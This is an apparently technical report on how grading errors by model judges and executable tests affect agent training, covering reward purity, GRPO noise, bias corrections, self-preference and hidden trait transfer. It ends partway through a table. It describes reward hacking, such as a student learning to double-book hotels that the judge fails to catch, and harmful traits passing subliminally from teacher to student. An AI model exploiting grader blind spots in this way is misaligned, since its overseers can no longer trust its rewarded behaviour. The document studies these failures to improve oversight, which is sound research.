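When two yes-or-no verdicts differ, exactly one of them is wrong. The nine disagreements therefore show that the two judges made at least nine errors between them, or 4.5 each on average. Any attempt that both judges got wrong counts as an agreement, so:

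average error rate = half the disagreement rate + the rate of shared errors

Suppose the judges had both accepted the same 20 failed attempts. They would still agree on 91 of the 100, but their average error rate would be 24.5%. The disagreement rate therefore sets a lower limit on the average error rate but no useful upper limit. Kappa doesn't fix this, because it corrects for chance agreement and not for shared mistakes.

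Kohli's panel showed that different models often make the same mistakes, which is especially likely when they read the same incomplete evidence. GLM-5.2 was also the default model for the rest of the pipeline, so it probably graded its own demonstrations, which raises the separate problem of self-preference.

Disagreement between judges doesn't show which one is right. Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with the standard judges of three benchmarks on almost 3,000 attempts and treated the Universal Verifier's verdicts as correct. On WebVoyager, the standard judge passed 74.6% of Fara-7B's attempts and the Universal Verifier passed 37.9%. Measured against the Universal Verifier's verdicts, the standard judge has a false-positive rate of 0.60. But Browserbase's annotators gave Fara-7B 62% in their separate run, which is closer to the standard judge's figure. The annotators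 may have been too lenient, as they perhaps were in their first round for CUAVerifierBench, or the Universal Verifier may be too strict.

If a developer can collect only a few human labels, having people grade the attempts on which two judges disagree will show which judge is right more often. People also have to check a random sample of the attempts that both judges passed, to find failures that both missed.

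## What wrong grades do to training

The same judge can supply clean training data for one model and mostly false rewards for another, because the share of rewarded attempts that actually succeeded depends on the model's success rate as well as on the judge's error rates.

### Purity and the success rate

Suppose a student makes 100 attempts and 20 succeed. The judge has a false-positive rate (FPR) of 8% and a false-negative rate (FNR) of 31%, as the Universal Verifier did on the 106 trajectories in CUAVerifierBench. It accepts 69% of the 20 successes, or 13.8, and 8% of the 80 failures, or 6.4. The purity is 13.8 ÷ 20.2, or 68%. For any success rate *s*:

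purity = *s* × (1 − FNR) ÷ [*s* × (1 − FNR) + (1 − *s*) × FPR]

The table applies this formula to three models. The first succeeds about as often as the GPT-5.4 teacher did on Online-Mind2Web.

| Model | Success rate | Successes accepted, per 100 attempts | Failures accepted, per 100 attempts | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 83% | 57.3 | 1.4 | 98% |
| Student | 20% | 13.8 | 6.4 | 68% |
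| Early student | 5% | 3.5 | 7.6 | 31% |

Almost all the teacher demonstrations that the judge keeps are successes, but more than two thirds of the rewards it gives the early student go to failures. A judge good enough to filter demonstrations can therefore be too weak to reward a student at the start of reinforcement learning. This is another reason to begin with imitation, which raises the student's success rate before the rewards start.

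For the early student, false positives matter much more than false negatives. Removing every false negative would raise purity from 31% to only 40%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 48%. Reaching 90% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.4%. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, people would have to label about 750 failed attempts and find that the judge had accepted none of them. CUAVerifierBench contains only about 150 failures.

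The table assumes that the judge has the same error rates for all three models, which is unlikely because a strong model's failures may be harder to spot. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, cites a test of a judge that had no reference answers. The share of wrong answers the judge caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model that wrote them got stronger. A false-positive rate of 30% would still leave the teacher's demonstrations with a purity of 92%. The early student's purity is more sensitive, falling from 48% at a false-positive rate of 4% to 18% at 16%.

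The effect of the success rate also appears in real audits. When Wang and colleagues tested VeriCUA, they ran a simpler judge on two sets of computer tasks, OSWorld and ScienceBoard. Its false-positive rates were similar, at 27.9% on OSWorld and 24.8% on ScienceBoard, but its purity was 68.2% on OSWorld and only 42.9% on ScienceBoard. The published rates imply that agents succeeded in about 44% of the OSWorld attempts and 24% of the ScienceBoard attempts. The judge also rejected a larger share of the successes on ScienceBoard, but this explains little of the difference in purity. Even with its OSWorld error rates, its purity on ScienceBoard would have been only about 45%.

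### How errors shrink the reward gap

Low purity directly harms a student that imitates the accepted attempts. In reinforcement learning, the student also learns from the attempts that the judge rejects, so it can improve even if most of the rewards go to failures, as long as the average reward is higher for successes than for failures.

Suppose the judge gives 1 for an accepted attempt and 0 for a rejected one, and its errors are random. A success then earns 1 with probability 1 − FNR, so its average reward is 1 − FNR. A failure earns 1 only when the judge accepts it by mistake, so its average reward is FPR. Subtracting one from the other gives:

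reward gap = 1 − FNR − FPR

A perfect grader has a gap of 1. On the 106 trajectories, the Universal Verifier has a gap of 1 − 0.31 − 0.08 = 0.61, and the WebVoyager judge running on GPT-4o has a gap of 1 − 0.12 − 0.60 = 0.28.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which also depends on the judge's errors. In a large group, the difference between the average advantage of a success and that of a failure is the reward gap divided by this standard deviation:

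| Student's success rate | Perfect grader | Universal Verifier | WebVoyager judge, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.50 | 1.52 | 0.59 |
| 5% | 4.59 | 1.95 | 0.58 |

With the Universal Verifier, the 20% student keeps 61% of the signal that a perfect grader would give, but the 5% student keeps only 42%. When a student rarely succeeds, each success stands out sharply from its group under a perfect grader. False positives make rewards more common, so real successes stand out less.

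### When noise slows learning and when it reverses it

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out where this process leads over a whole training run. In the simplest version of their analysis, a student's answer to a task is either good or bad, and *p* is the probability that it is bad. Under GRPO, *p* changes at this rate:

rate of change of *p* = −*η* × (reward gap ÷ *σ*) × *p*² × (1 − *p*)²

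Here *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except the reward gap is positive, so the sign of the gap determines whether bad answers become rarer or more common. If the two error rates add up to less than 1, bad answers become rarer and the student improves. If the sum is exactly 1, the judge accepts successes and failures equally often, and the student drifts in no consistent direction. If the sum is more than 1, the judge accepts failures more often than successes, and training makes the student worse.

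Under the formula, as long as the gap is positive, training ends at the same point as it would with correct grading, where every answer is good, and noise affects only the speed. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a gap of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect grader.

They tested the analysis by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems. Unit tests checked each answer, and a program then flipped some of the results at random. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first try. The results below are averages over five runs of 1,410 training steps each.

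| Reward gap | FPR | FNR | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed where the formula predicted. As Rad and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment doesn't show that noisy training eventually catches up, because every run stopped after the same number of steps, when the noisy runs were still behind.

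In many real training runs, the student with the noisy judge would not catch up, even with longer training. Developers often add a KL penalty, which discourages the student from moving too far from its starting model. Noise weakens the push towards better answers but not the penalty, so the two balance at a lower success rate. Rad and colleagues derive this result, as do El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) in *Noise-corrected GRPO*.

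Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, the grader reversed the rewards on 40% of the maths questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% under correct grading. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although the analysis predicted that its reward gap of 0.4 would only slow learning.

Even the worst judge in the CUAVerifierBench audit has a positive gap, so if the judges' errors were random, training on their grades would not make the agent worse.

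### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows a judge's error rates can adjust the rewards to be right on average. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. The first, backward correction, replaces each reward with:

corrected reward = (reward − FPR) ÷ (1 − FPR − FNR)

With the Universal Verifier's rates, the reward for an acceptance becomes (1 − 0.08) ÷ 0.61 = 1.51 and the reward for a rejection becomes −0.08 ÷ 0.61 = −0.13. A success then earns 0.69 × 1.51 − 0.31 × 0.13 = 1 on average, and a failure earns 0, as they would with a perfect grader. But the rewards vary more. The two possible rewards are 1.64 apart for the Universal Verifier and 3.57 apart for the WebVoyager judge, so a single wrong verdict has a larger effect.

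Forward correction needs only the false-negative rate (FNR). It multiplies the update from each accepted attempt by FNR and the update from each rejected attempt by FNR − 1, which are 0.31 and −0.69 in this example. For successes, the average multiplier is 0.69 × 0.31 − 0.31 × 0.69 = 0. For failures, it is 0.08 × 0.31 − 0.92 × 0.69 = −0.61. On average, training therefore only pushes the student away from failures. This moves it in the same direction as correct rewards would, because making failures less probable makes successes more probable.

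Ordinary GRPO cancels the backward correction. If a group's rewards are 1.51 and −0.13 instead of 1 and 0, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages. Cai and colleagues avoid this by using the corrected values directly in place of GRPO's advantages. El Mansouri and colleagues still subtract the group average, but they either skip the division, as the variant Dr. GRPO does, or divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that correct rewards would have had.

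Cai and colleagues tested forward correction on maths problems with a rule-based checker, which tends to reject correct answers in an unexpected format. During training, they sent a sample of the rejected answers to a small language model and used its verdicts to estimate the false-negative rate. Across four students, the correction raised the average score on six benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the uncorrected checker. Letting the small model overturn rejections directly lowered the average for three of the four, perhaps because it also accepted some wrong answers.

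El Mansouri and colleagues estimated both error rates in advance. They set aside 20% of GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, and changed the numbers in half of the correct answers to make them wrong. They then measured how often two scoring models accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones. These are the final accuracies of two students trained with Dr. GRPO.

| Scoring model | FPR | FNR | Reward gap | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected |
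|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.216 | 0.324 | 0.46 | 64.0% | 68.5% | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 0.020 | 0.392 | 0.59 | 52.5% | 59.2% | 70.9% | 73.2% |

The correction helped in every case, but some of the differences may be chance. When El Mansouri and colleagues corrected the rewards but kept ordinary GRPO's divisor, accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one scoring model and rose by 0.8 points with the other. Under their own theory, it should not have changed. If results vary that much between equivalent runs, gains of 2 or 3 points are weak evidence.

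The correction also doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. In Dr. GRPO, it multiplies every advantage by the same number, 1 divided by the reward gap. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes Cai and colleagues' method as effectively a change in the learning rate. A larger step can compensate for a weak signal, but a failure that the judge accepted still gets a higher reward than a success that it rejected.

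For agent tasks, even the grader's error rates are hard to know. The Universal Verifier's reward gap is 0.61 when measured against the annotators' second-round labels, but 0.33 against their first-round labels. Backward correction would make an acceptance worth 1.51 using the second-round labels and 2.88 using the first-round labels.

### When errors depend on what the student does

The analysis and both corrections assume that the judge's errors are random, meaning that every failed attempt has the same chance of being accepted and every successful attempt has the same chance of being rejected. Errors are systematic if they depend on the task or on some feature of the attempt.

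Suppose the hotel judge never detects double bookings, where the agent makes a new booking without cancelling the old one, but catches every other kind of failure. At first, 8% of the student's failures are double bookings, so the judge's false-positive rate is 8%. It still rejects 31% of successes, so an audit would give the same gap of 0.61 as before.

But the average reward is 0.69 for a success and 1 for a double booking, so the student could earn the most by double-booking every time. Whether it learns to do so depends partly on how often it already makes this mistake. If all of its failures become double bookings, the false-positive rate reaches 100% and the reward gap falls to 1 − 0.31 − 1 = −0.31. The audit was accurate at the time, but it couldn't show what the rate would be later.

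Egashira and colleagues introduced errors of both kinds in a controlled experiment. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and graded the results with a program that had the correct answers but made mistakes they had chosen. Random errors mostly slowed learning. A systematic false negative, in which the program rejected correct answers that used a common maths format, had the same effect. The model stopped using the format and then learned normally.

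Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the grading program accepted answers that were close to correct, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every attempt then earned the same reward, and progress stalled. When the program accepted any answer that contained a certain word, the effect depended on the word. Gupta and Joshi report final success rates of 85.6% with correct grading, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". The initial false-positive rate predicted the outcome poorly, because training could collapse even when that rate was very low.

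Some systematic errors do little harm, because the student can't easily produce the feature that triggers them. In another study from the survey, incomplete unit tests accepted some wrong programs, which raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2.

The corrections have had mixed results against systematic errors. Cai and colleagues made the false-negative rate depend on the answer's format, setting it to 5% for some formats and 45% for others. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% before training, 17.6% after uncorrected training, 31.2% with backward correction, and 31.9% with forward correction. But Gupta and Joshi report that forward correction failed, even with the true error rates, when other researchers replaced the reference answers with the model's own typical mistakes. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against a false positive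 that the student could learn to trigger.

A judge's error rate can also vary by task. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. This difference is lost in a single average rate. A student trained with such a judge would get the least credit for solving the hardest problems, which are the successes it most needs to repeat.

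The effect of grading errors also depends on whether they reverse all the rewards in a group or only some. In one study in the survey, reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of groups kept the best result within 2 points of what correct grading achieved, while reversing 10% of individual rewards led to a drop of 3.0 to 4.7 points. This is probably because, in a group of only failures or only successes, reversing every reward leaves them all equal, while reversing one creates a false difference between them.

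### False positives or false negatives?

Rad and colleagues' experiment suggests that false positives do more harm than false negatives. With a reward gap of 0.3, the model trained with only false negatives solved 16.0% of the problems, and the one trained with only false positives solved 14.6%. Their formula helps explain this. For a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, the reward gap divided by the standard deviation of the reward is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. The real difference is smaller in groups of eight, because about 73% of the groups with only false negatives would contain no accepted attempt.

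The formula gives the opposite answer for a student that usually succeeds. The Universal Verifier wrongly accepts 8% of failures and wrongly rejects 31% of successes. A second judge with those rates swapped would have the same reward gap of 0.61. For a student with a 20% success rate, the first judge gives a signal of 1.52 and the second gives 1.23. At an 80% success rate, the first gives 1.23 and the second gives 1.52. If errors are random, a developer should therefore worry more about false positives early in training and false negatives later.

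Systematic errors strengthen the case against false positives, because the student can earn rewards by repeating whatever the grader wrongly accepts. The student can only avoid a false negative by finding another way to succeed, which is often harmless but can have odd results. In one experiment, a checker rejected correct answers in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese.

False negatives still hurt training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which repairing a rule-based checker's wrong rejections raised the final score from 51.8% to 54.5%. Fewer false positives also don't guarantee better training. In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, both students learned less from AceMath-7B-RM than from the other scoring model, even though AceMath-7B-RM had far fewer false positives and a larger reward gap. The error rates were measured on correct solutions with altered numbers, which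 are not much like real mistakes, so they may not apply to the students' own answers.

Almost all of this evidence comes from maths and programming, where each attempt is a single answer. Gupta and Joshi searched for studies up to September 2026 and found none on how grading errors affect the training of agents on long tasks. They recommend measuring both error rates on the student's own attempts at the start and end of training. For a web agent, this means paying people to label a second sample of trajectories.

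## When the same model demonstrates and grades

A judge with an 8% false-positive rate supplies clean demonstrations if it catches the teacher's failures as often as it catches other agents' failures. It may not catch them as often when the teacher and judge are the same model, or are closely related like the sibling models in Fara-1.5.

### Favouritism, shared mistakes and inherited style

Self-preference means that a judge scores its own work, or a relative's, higher than equally good work by another model.

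A judge can share the teacher's errors without favouring the teacher. Suppose a hotel site labels a room "pay at the property", and the teacher takes this to mean cancellation is free. A judge running on the same model may misread the label the same way and accept the booking. It would accept this mistake from any agent, but the teacher is especially likely to make it.

A student that copies a teacher's demonstrations also picks up the teacher's phrasing and layout. If the judge is related to the teacher and favors that style, the student scores higher without doing the task any better.

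To tell self-preference from shared errors, a developer can give the judge failed attempts from several models. A judge with self-preference accepts its own failures more often than equally obvious failures by other models. If the problem is shared errors, the judge accepts the same kinds of mistakes regardless of which model made them. To test for inherited style, the developer can rewrite the student's messages in neutral wording and see whether the scores fall.

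### What a shared blind spot costs

In the earlier purity example, the teacher fails 17% of the time and an independent judge accepts 8% of failures, so about 1.4% of all attempts are wrong but still enter the training set.

Now suppose the judge shares the misunderstandings behind half of the teacher's failures and accepts all of those, but still catches 92% of the rest. The share of attempts that are wrong but accepted becomes 0.085 + 0.085 × 0.08, or about 9.2%. The table assumes that both judges reject 31% of successes.

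| Per 100 teacher attempts | Independent judge | Judge with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 57.3 | 57.3 |
| Failures accepted | 1.4 | 9.2 |
| Purity | 98% | 86% |

The 9.2 failures may also do more harm than their number suggests, because many of them repeat the same few mistakes.

An audit can miss the problem if it uses another agent's attempts. The 8% rate comes from attempts by Fara-7B, so it doesn't show how often the judge would miss failures by GPT-5.4, the Fara-1.5 teacher. Checking the accepted demonstrations is more useful. In a random sample of 100 of them, people should find about 2 failures with the independent judge and about 14 with the other judge.

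### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

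Using a judge from another company helped less than one might expect. On the first set, coming from the same company raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by only about 2 percentage points, after adjusting for accuracy. Accuracy mattered more, and two strong models from different companies tended to share more errors than two average models from the same company. On the second set, a shared company added about 7 points and a shared architecture about 8. Some of the agreement between strong models may come from mistakes in the answer key, because two models that both answer a mislabelled question correctly are counted as sharing an error.

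Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the other models. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the model that supplied the key, because they shared some of its wrong answers. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, which lost marks for being right where the key was wrong.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark free-text answers to difficult questions as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. One of these judges, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, which have a fixed answer key, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

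The pattern extended beyond model families. Goel and colleagues measured how often each judge and each model gave the same answers, beyond the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. Judges gave higher scores to models that answered as they did. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. These correlations don't separate favouritism from shared errors, but shared errors are enough to explain them, because a judge that makes the same mistake as a model will mark the model's wrong answer as right.

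The nine judges were open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and all are now old. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved, which suggests the problem persists. Kohli's 2026 panel of judges also shared many errors, though not on agent tasks.

### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied the style that student models inherit from their teachers. They had GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-flash and LLaMA-3.3-70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained separate students to imitate each set of answers. The students started from versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B that had not yet learned to follow instructions, so they had no style from an earlier teacher. The three teachers then judged pairs of students on the chat questions in Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

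The leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge:

excess for one student = (win rate under its own teacher − average win rate under both judges) ÷ average win rate under both judges

The leakage score is the average excess of the two students. Suppose two equally good students each win 60% of comparisons when their own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does. Each student's average is 50%, so each has an excess of (60 − 50) ÷ 50 = 20%, and the leakage score is also 20%.

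For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%, equivalent to a student winning about 62% of comparisons under one judge and 38% under the other. Li and colleagues then varied how the teacher and judge were related for this pair.

| Relation between teacher and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had learned from the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
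| Teacher had learned from the judge, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Different models from the same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the two inheritance rows, a Mistral model first imitated the judge and then wrote the training answers for a new student. The judge therefore favoured a student that had never seen the judge's own answers. The low score in the last row may partly reflect weaker judges, GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini-1.0-pro, because random verdicts would also push the score towards zero.

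The size of the effect depends heavily on the pair of teachers. With Qwen students, the score was 27.9% for GPT-4o and Gemini but only 1.7% for GPT-4o and LLaMA. Because the score compares two judges, a value near zero could mean that neither is biased or that both are biased toward the same style.

The score also depended on how the student learned. It fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the teachers only chose between two answers the student had written and training favoured the chosen one. Copying a teacher's words seems to transfer more of its style than learning from its choices does. A reinforcement learning stage might therefore add less of this bias than the imitation stage before it, though a long run with thousands of verdicts is a much harsher test than one round of comparisons.

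The judges favoured their own students' answers even though they did little better than guessing when asked to identify them. The answers carried a recognisable style, since a small text classifier could tell with 82.4% accuracy which of the three teachers a student had learned from. Rewriting the answers to remove style cut the leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

### Judging opinions and judging outcomes

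Li and colleagues had a judge choose the better of two chat answers. No fact determines which is better, and the judge is supposed to assess wording too. Leakage was lowest for questions with a definite answer, such as maths problems, and higher for writing and programming.

A judge of a hotel booking has less room for taste, because it can check whether the confirmation page shows the requested date of 26 December. But many agent rubrics also include criteria that are partly a matter of taste, such as whether the agent wasted clicks or whether a reasonable user would accept a substitute product. The teacher's style could influence scores on these criteria without affecting the date check.

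A teacher and judge can share errors even when a task has a definite answer. Goel and colleagues used questions with right answers, but the judges had to rely on their own knowledge to recognise them. The risk of shared errors depends mainly on whether the judge has evidence that could correct a false belief. If teacher and judge both misread the "pay at the property" label, a screenshot of the label won't help, but the hotel's cancellation terms might.

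### What tests on agents have found

GPT-6 Astra seemed to judge its own work strictly when Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRoboCritic*, used it both to control robots and to grade the results. It attempted tasks from 12 robot benchmarks and stated a purpose for each action, such as closing the gripper around a block. As the critic, it used camera images from before and after the action to decide whether the robot had achieved that purpose. Du and colleagues used the grades to analyse failures, not to train the robot's controller.

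People labelled 400 of these actions and found that 264 had failed. Astra passed 19 of the failures, or 7.2%. Du and colleagues report that five other critics without special training passed 25% to 31% of them. Two of the five were Claude models, so in this test judges from another company were more lenient towards Astra than Astra was towards itself.

Astra achieved this partly by grading every action strictly. It misgraded 83 of the 400 actions, almost as many as Claude Fable 5.2, which misgraded 87. Its published accuracy and kappa imply that it rejected about 64 of the 136 successful actions, a false-negative rate of about 47%. It could still be more lenient toward its own actions than toward another model's, but testing that would require having it grade another model's actions as well.

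The choice of test actions also favoured Astra. Du and colleagues drew them from a pool in which Astra had labelled three actions as failures for every one it labelled as a success, whereas in the full data set it passed nearly eight actions for every one it failed. About a fifth of the test actions it passed (19 of roughly 91) were failures. If the same share of its passes in the full data set were wrong, it missed more failures there than it caught. This estimate may be too harsh, because the annotators accepted Astra's label in most cases when they reviewed the disagreements. But they could see its critique during that review, which could have swayed them, as in the Browserbase audit.

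The test could not detect one important kind of shared error, misunderstanding the task, because the critic compared each action with the purpose Astra had stated, not with what the task required. If the task was to press key 3 but Astra said it would press key 7 and did so, even a perfect critic would count the action as a success.

Two studies of text-based agents looked for self-preference and found no consistent sign of it. *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) generated 1,000 pairs of customer service conversations, with instructions that made the agent perform better in one than in the other. A judge scored each conversation separately and was right if it gave the better one a higher score. Three of the 25 judges had also generated some of the conversations. The last column shows how much the average accuracy of all 25 judges differed between the same two groups of pairs.

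| Judge | Accuracy on its own pairs | Accuracy on other pairs | Difference | Difference for all judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.5% | 77.4% | +9.1 | +7.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68.3% | 68.9% | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| nemotron-lightning-3.5 | 52.1% | 67.8% | −15.7 | −7.6 |

Most of gpt-oss-120b's apparent advantage in judging its own conversations disappears in this comparison, because other judges also found those pairs easier. But Chang and colleagues measured whether judges could tell good work from bad, which is a poor test of favouritism. Both conversations in a pair came from the same model, so a judge that added the same bonus to all of its own work would still rank them correctly.

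*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring generosity. GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models judged each step taken by customer service agents from both families and flagged apparent errors. No judge flagged significantly fewer steps by its own family. People then checked the flags but did not look for errors the judges had missed, so the study can't show whether a judge missed more errors by agents from its own family.

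The checked flags contain one weak hint that a grader favors its own model family. On the retail tasks, GPT-OSS-120B with high reasoning effort raised 38 false alarms about the Qwen3 agent and 23 about the agent from its own family, over a similar number of steps. With low reasoning effort, the counts were almost equal, at 91 and 89. Qwen3 raised 10 about itself and 12 about the GPT-OSS agent. Since the gap appears in only one of the three settings, it could easily be chance.

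These studies suggest that strong self-preference in agent judging is unlikely, at least for the models tested. They are much weaker evidence against shared errors, which none of them was designed to measure.

### Remedies and their limits

A judge from another developer should reduce self-preference and the advantage a student gets from inheriting the teacher's style, but it may share many of the teacher's factual mistakes and may also be a worse judge. In the robot test, replacing Astra with a Claude model would have passed more failures, so independence alone is a poor reason to choose a judge. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and graded model against known answers.

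Fresh evidence, such as a query to the hotel's database, catches more of the errors that the teacher and judge share, but it doesn't help when both misunderstand the request. If the user wrote "next Friday" and both picked the wrong week, the database will show the date the judge expects. Catching that mistake requires checking with the user or comparing the booking with a correct result stored when the task was written.

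Removing style from the judge's input is easy, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. Rewriting reduced leakage in one of the experiments by Li and colleagues, but paraphrasing didn't help in another, which compared GPT-4's verdicts with human labels. There, GPT-4 wrongly favoured its students' answers 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly favoured the alternatives. With paraphrasing, the gap was 18.7 points, while adjusting the scores using a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3. A judge of agents can avoid some of the problem by ignoring the agent's closing message when the screenshots are enough to grade the task.

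A developer can also keep one model in both roles and correct its grading during training, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K2 in 2025. On open-ended requests, the model compared its own answers against rubrics, and its preferences supplied the reward. Meanwhile, Moonshot kept training the model as a critic on its latest attempts at tasks that a program could check. The hope is that learning to recognise correct work on those tasks will also improve the critic's judgement where no check exists.

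This keeps the critic up to date with the student and can correct a shared error if the checkable tasks expose it. But a program that checks maths answers can't test whether a reply is tactful or a substitute product is acceptable, so the critic's preferences may persist where it has the most discretion.

### Traits that no filter can see

A teacher may pass on traits that don't appear in its demonstrations. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't a plain list, then trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The researchers saw similar effects with code and written reasoning. In one case, a teacher's harmful behaviour carried over even though they had filtered out its wrong or visibly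 harmful answers.

A stricter judge would not have solved this, because each example was acceptable by itself and the trait lay in small statistical patterns across many examples. The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, so a GPT teacher is unlikely to pass hidden traits to a Qwen student in this way. The risk is greater when a model trains on its own filtered attempts, as GLM-4.6 did in *daVinci-Agency*, or when a large model teaches a smaller one built from the same starting weights.

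The transfer also seems fragile. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, found that small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts were usually enough to suppress it. Agent demonstrations leave less room for paraphrase than chat does, because the student must copy clicks and commands exactly. A developer could still reword the requests and the teacher's written reasoning.

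## How executable tests compare with model judges

Executable tests avoid several of the problems that arise when related models demonstrate and grade tasks. For example, a program that looks up a reservation in the hotel's database isn't affected by the agent's writing style, and it won't repeat the teacher's misreading of "pay at the property". But someone has to write the test, and it can only check what its author thought of.

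### How a test grades an agent

A software repair task usually comes with unit tests, short programs that run the repaired code and compare its behaviour with the expected result. The repair normally earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. Before using a task, dataset makers run its tests on the original code, where some should fail, and on the human developers' repair, where all should pass.

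For an agent that uses applications, the program inspects the state the agent left behind. After the hotel booking change, it could run four checks on the database:

- The booking starts on 21 December.
- The booking ends on 26 December.
- The room is the same as before.
- The guest has only one active booking.

An agent that changes only the arrival date passes three of the four checks. An agent that makes a second booking and forgets to cancel the first fails only the last check. If the author had left that check out, the double booking would count as a complete success.

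*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides checks of this kind for 33 desktop applications. For each application, a coding agent wrote a program that inspects its state through the most reliable channel available, such as a settings database, a saved file or a browser's debugging interface. Each task has 6.9 checks on average, and its score is the share of checks passed. GPT-5.4 averaged a score of 88.4% but passed every check on only 68.3% of the 1,000 tasks.

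An end-state check doesn't depend on how the agent reached that state, so it can grade agents that work in different ways. On 343 of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 73.0% of the time when it used the graphical interface and 67.2% when it used typed commands and scripts. A judge that relies on screenshots would have had much less evidence about the runs that used commands and scripts.

### What a test costs to write

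Code that checks whether an agent completed a task is cheap to write if the developer already controls the application. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, used GPT-5 to generate whole applications, along with tasks and checking code. The checking code cost about 2 cents each time, compared with about 13 cents for an application's own code and 14 cents for the invented data in its database.

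An inspection program can pass its own tests and still contain mistakes. After their programs had passed, Wei and colleagues ran a strong agent on 450 fairly simple tasks and had a language model grade the same attempts. The program and the model disagreed on 159 tasks, and the program was wrong on 76 of these, or 17% of all the tasks. An automated process fixed 68 of the 76 within three rounds.

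As with a comparison of two judges, this method misses any mistakes that the program and the model share.

### What a test can't express

Wei and colleagues set aside 17 tasks because each had at least one requirement that a program couldn't check. For example, a program can confirm that a diagram contains two boxes and an arrow, but whether the arrow appears to connect the right boxes may be hard for it to check. Other such requirements concern layout and alignment.

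Tests also work poorly for live websites and open-ended requests, such as the one about dive bars in Williamsburg. If a developer grades only with tests, the student gets no training on these tasks.

### Tests that reject correct work

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) compared the rules that web benchmarks use for grading with 12 language model judges. Experts graded 1,302 trajectories from five benchmarks, produced by agents running on four models. One task asked for the national park closest to Maine's largest city. The agent answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, and the rule rejected the answer because it contained words other than the park's name.

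Of the attempts the rules accepted, 83.8% were real successes, but the rules accepted only 55.9% of all the successes. Among the model judges, the highest such share of real successes was 69.8%, from a judge running on GPT-4o that accepted 83.1% of all the successes. For every 100 successful attempts, the rules therefore accept about 56 successes and 11 failures, while this judge accepts about 83 successes and 36 failures.

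| Grader | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark rules | 55.9 | 10.8 | 83.8% |
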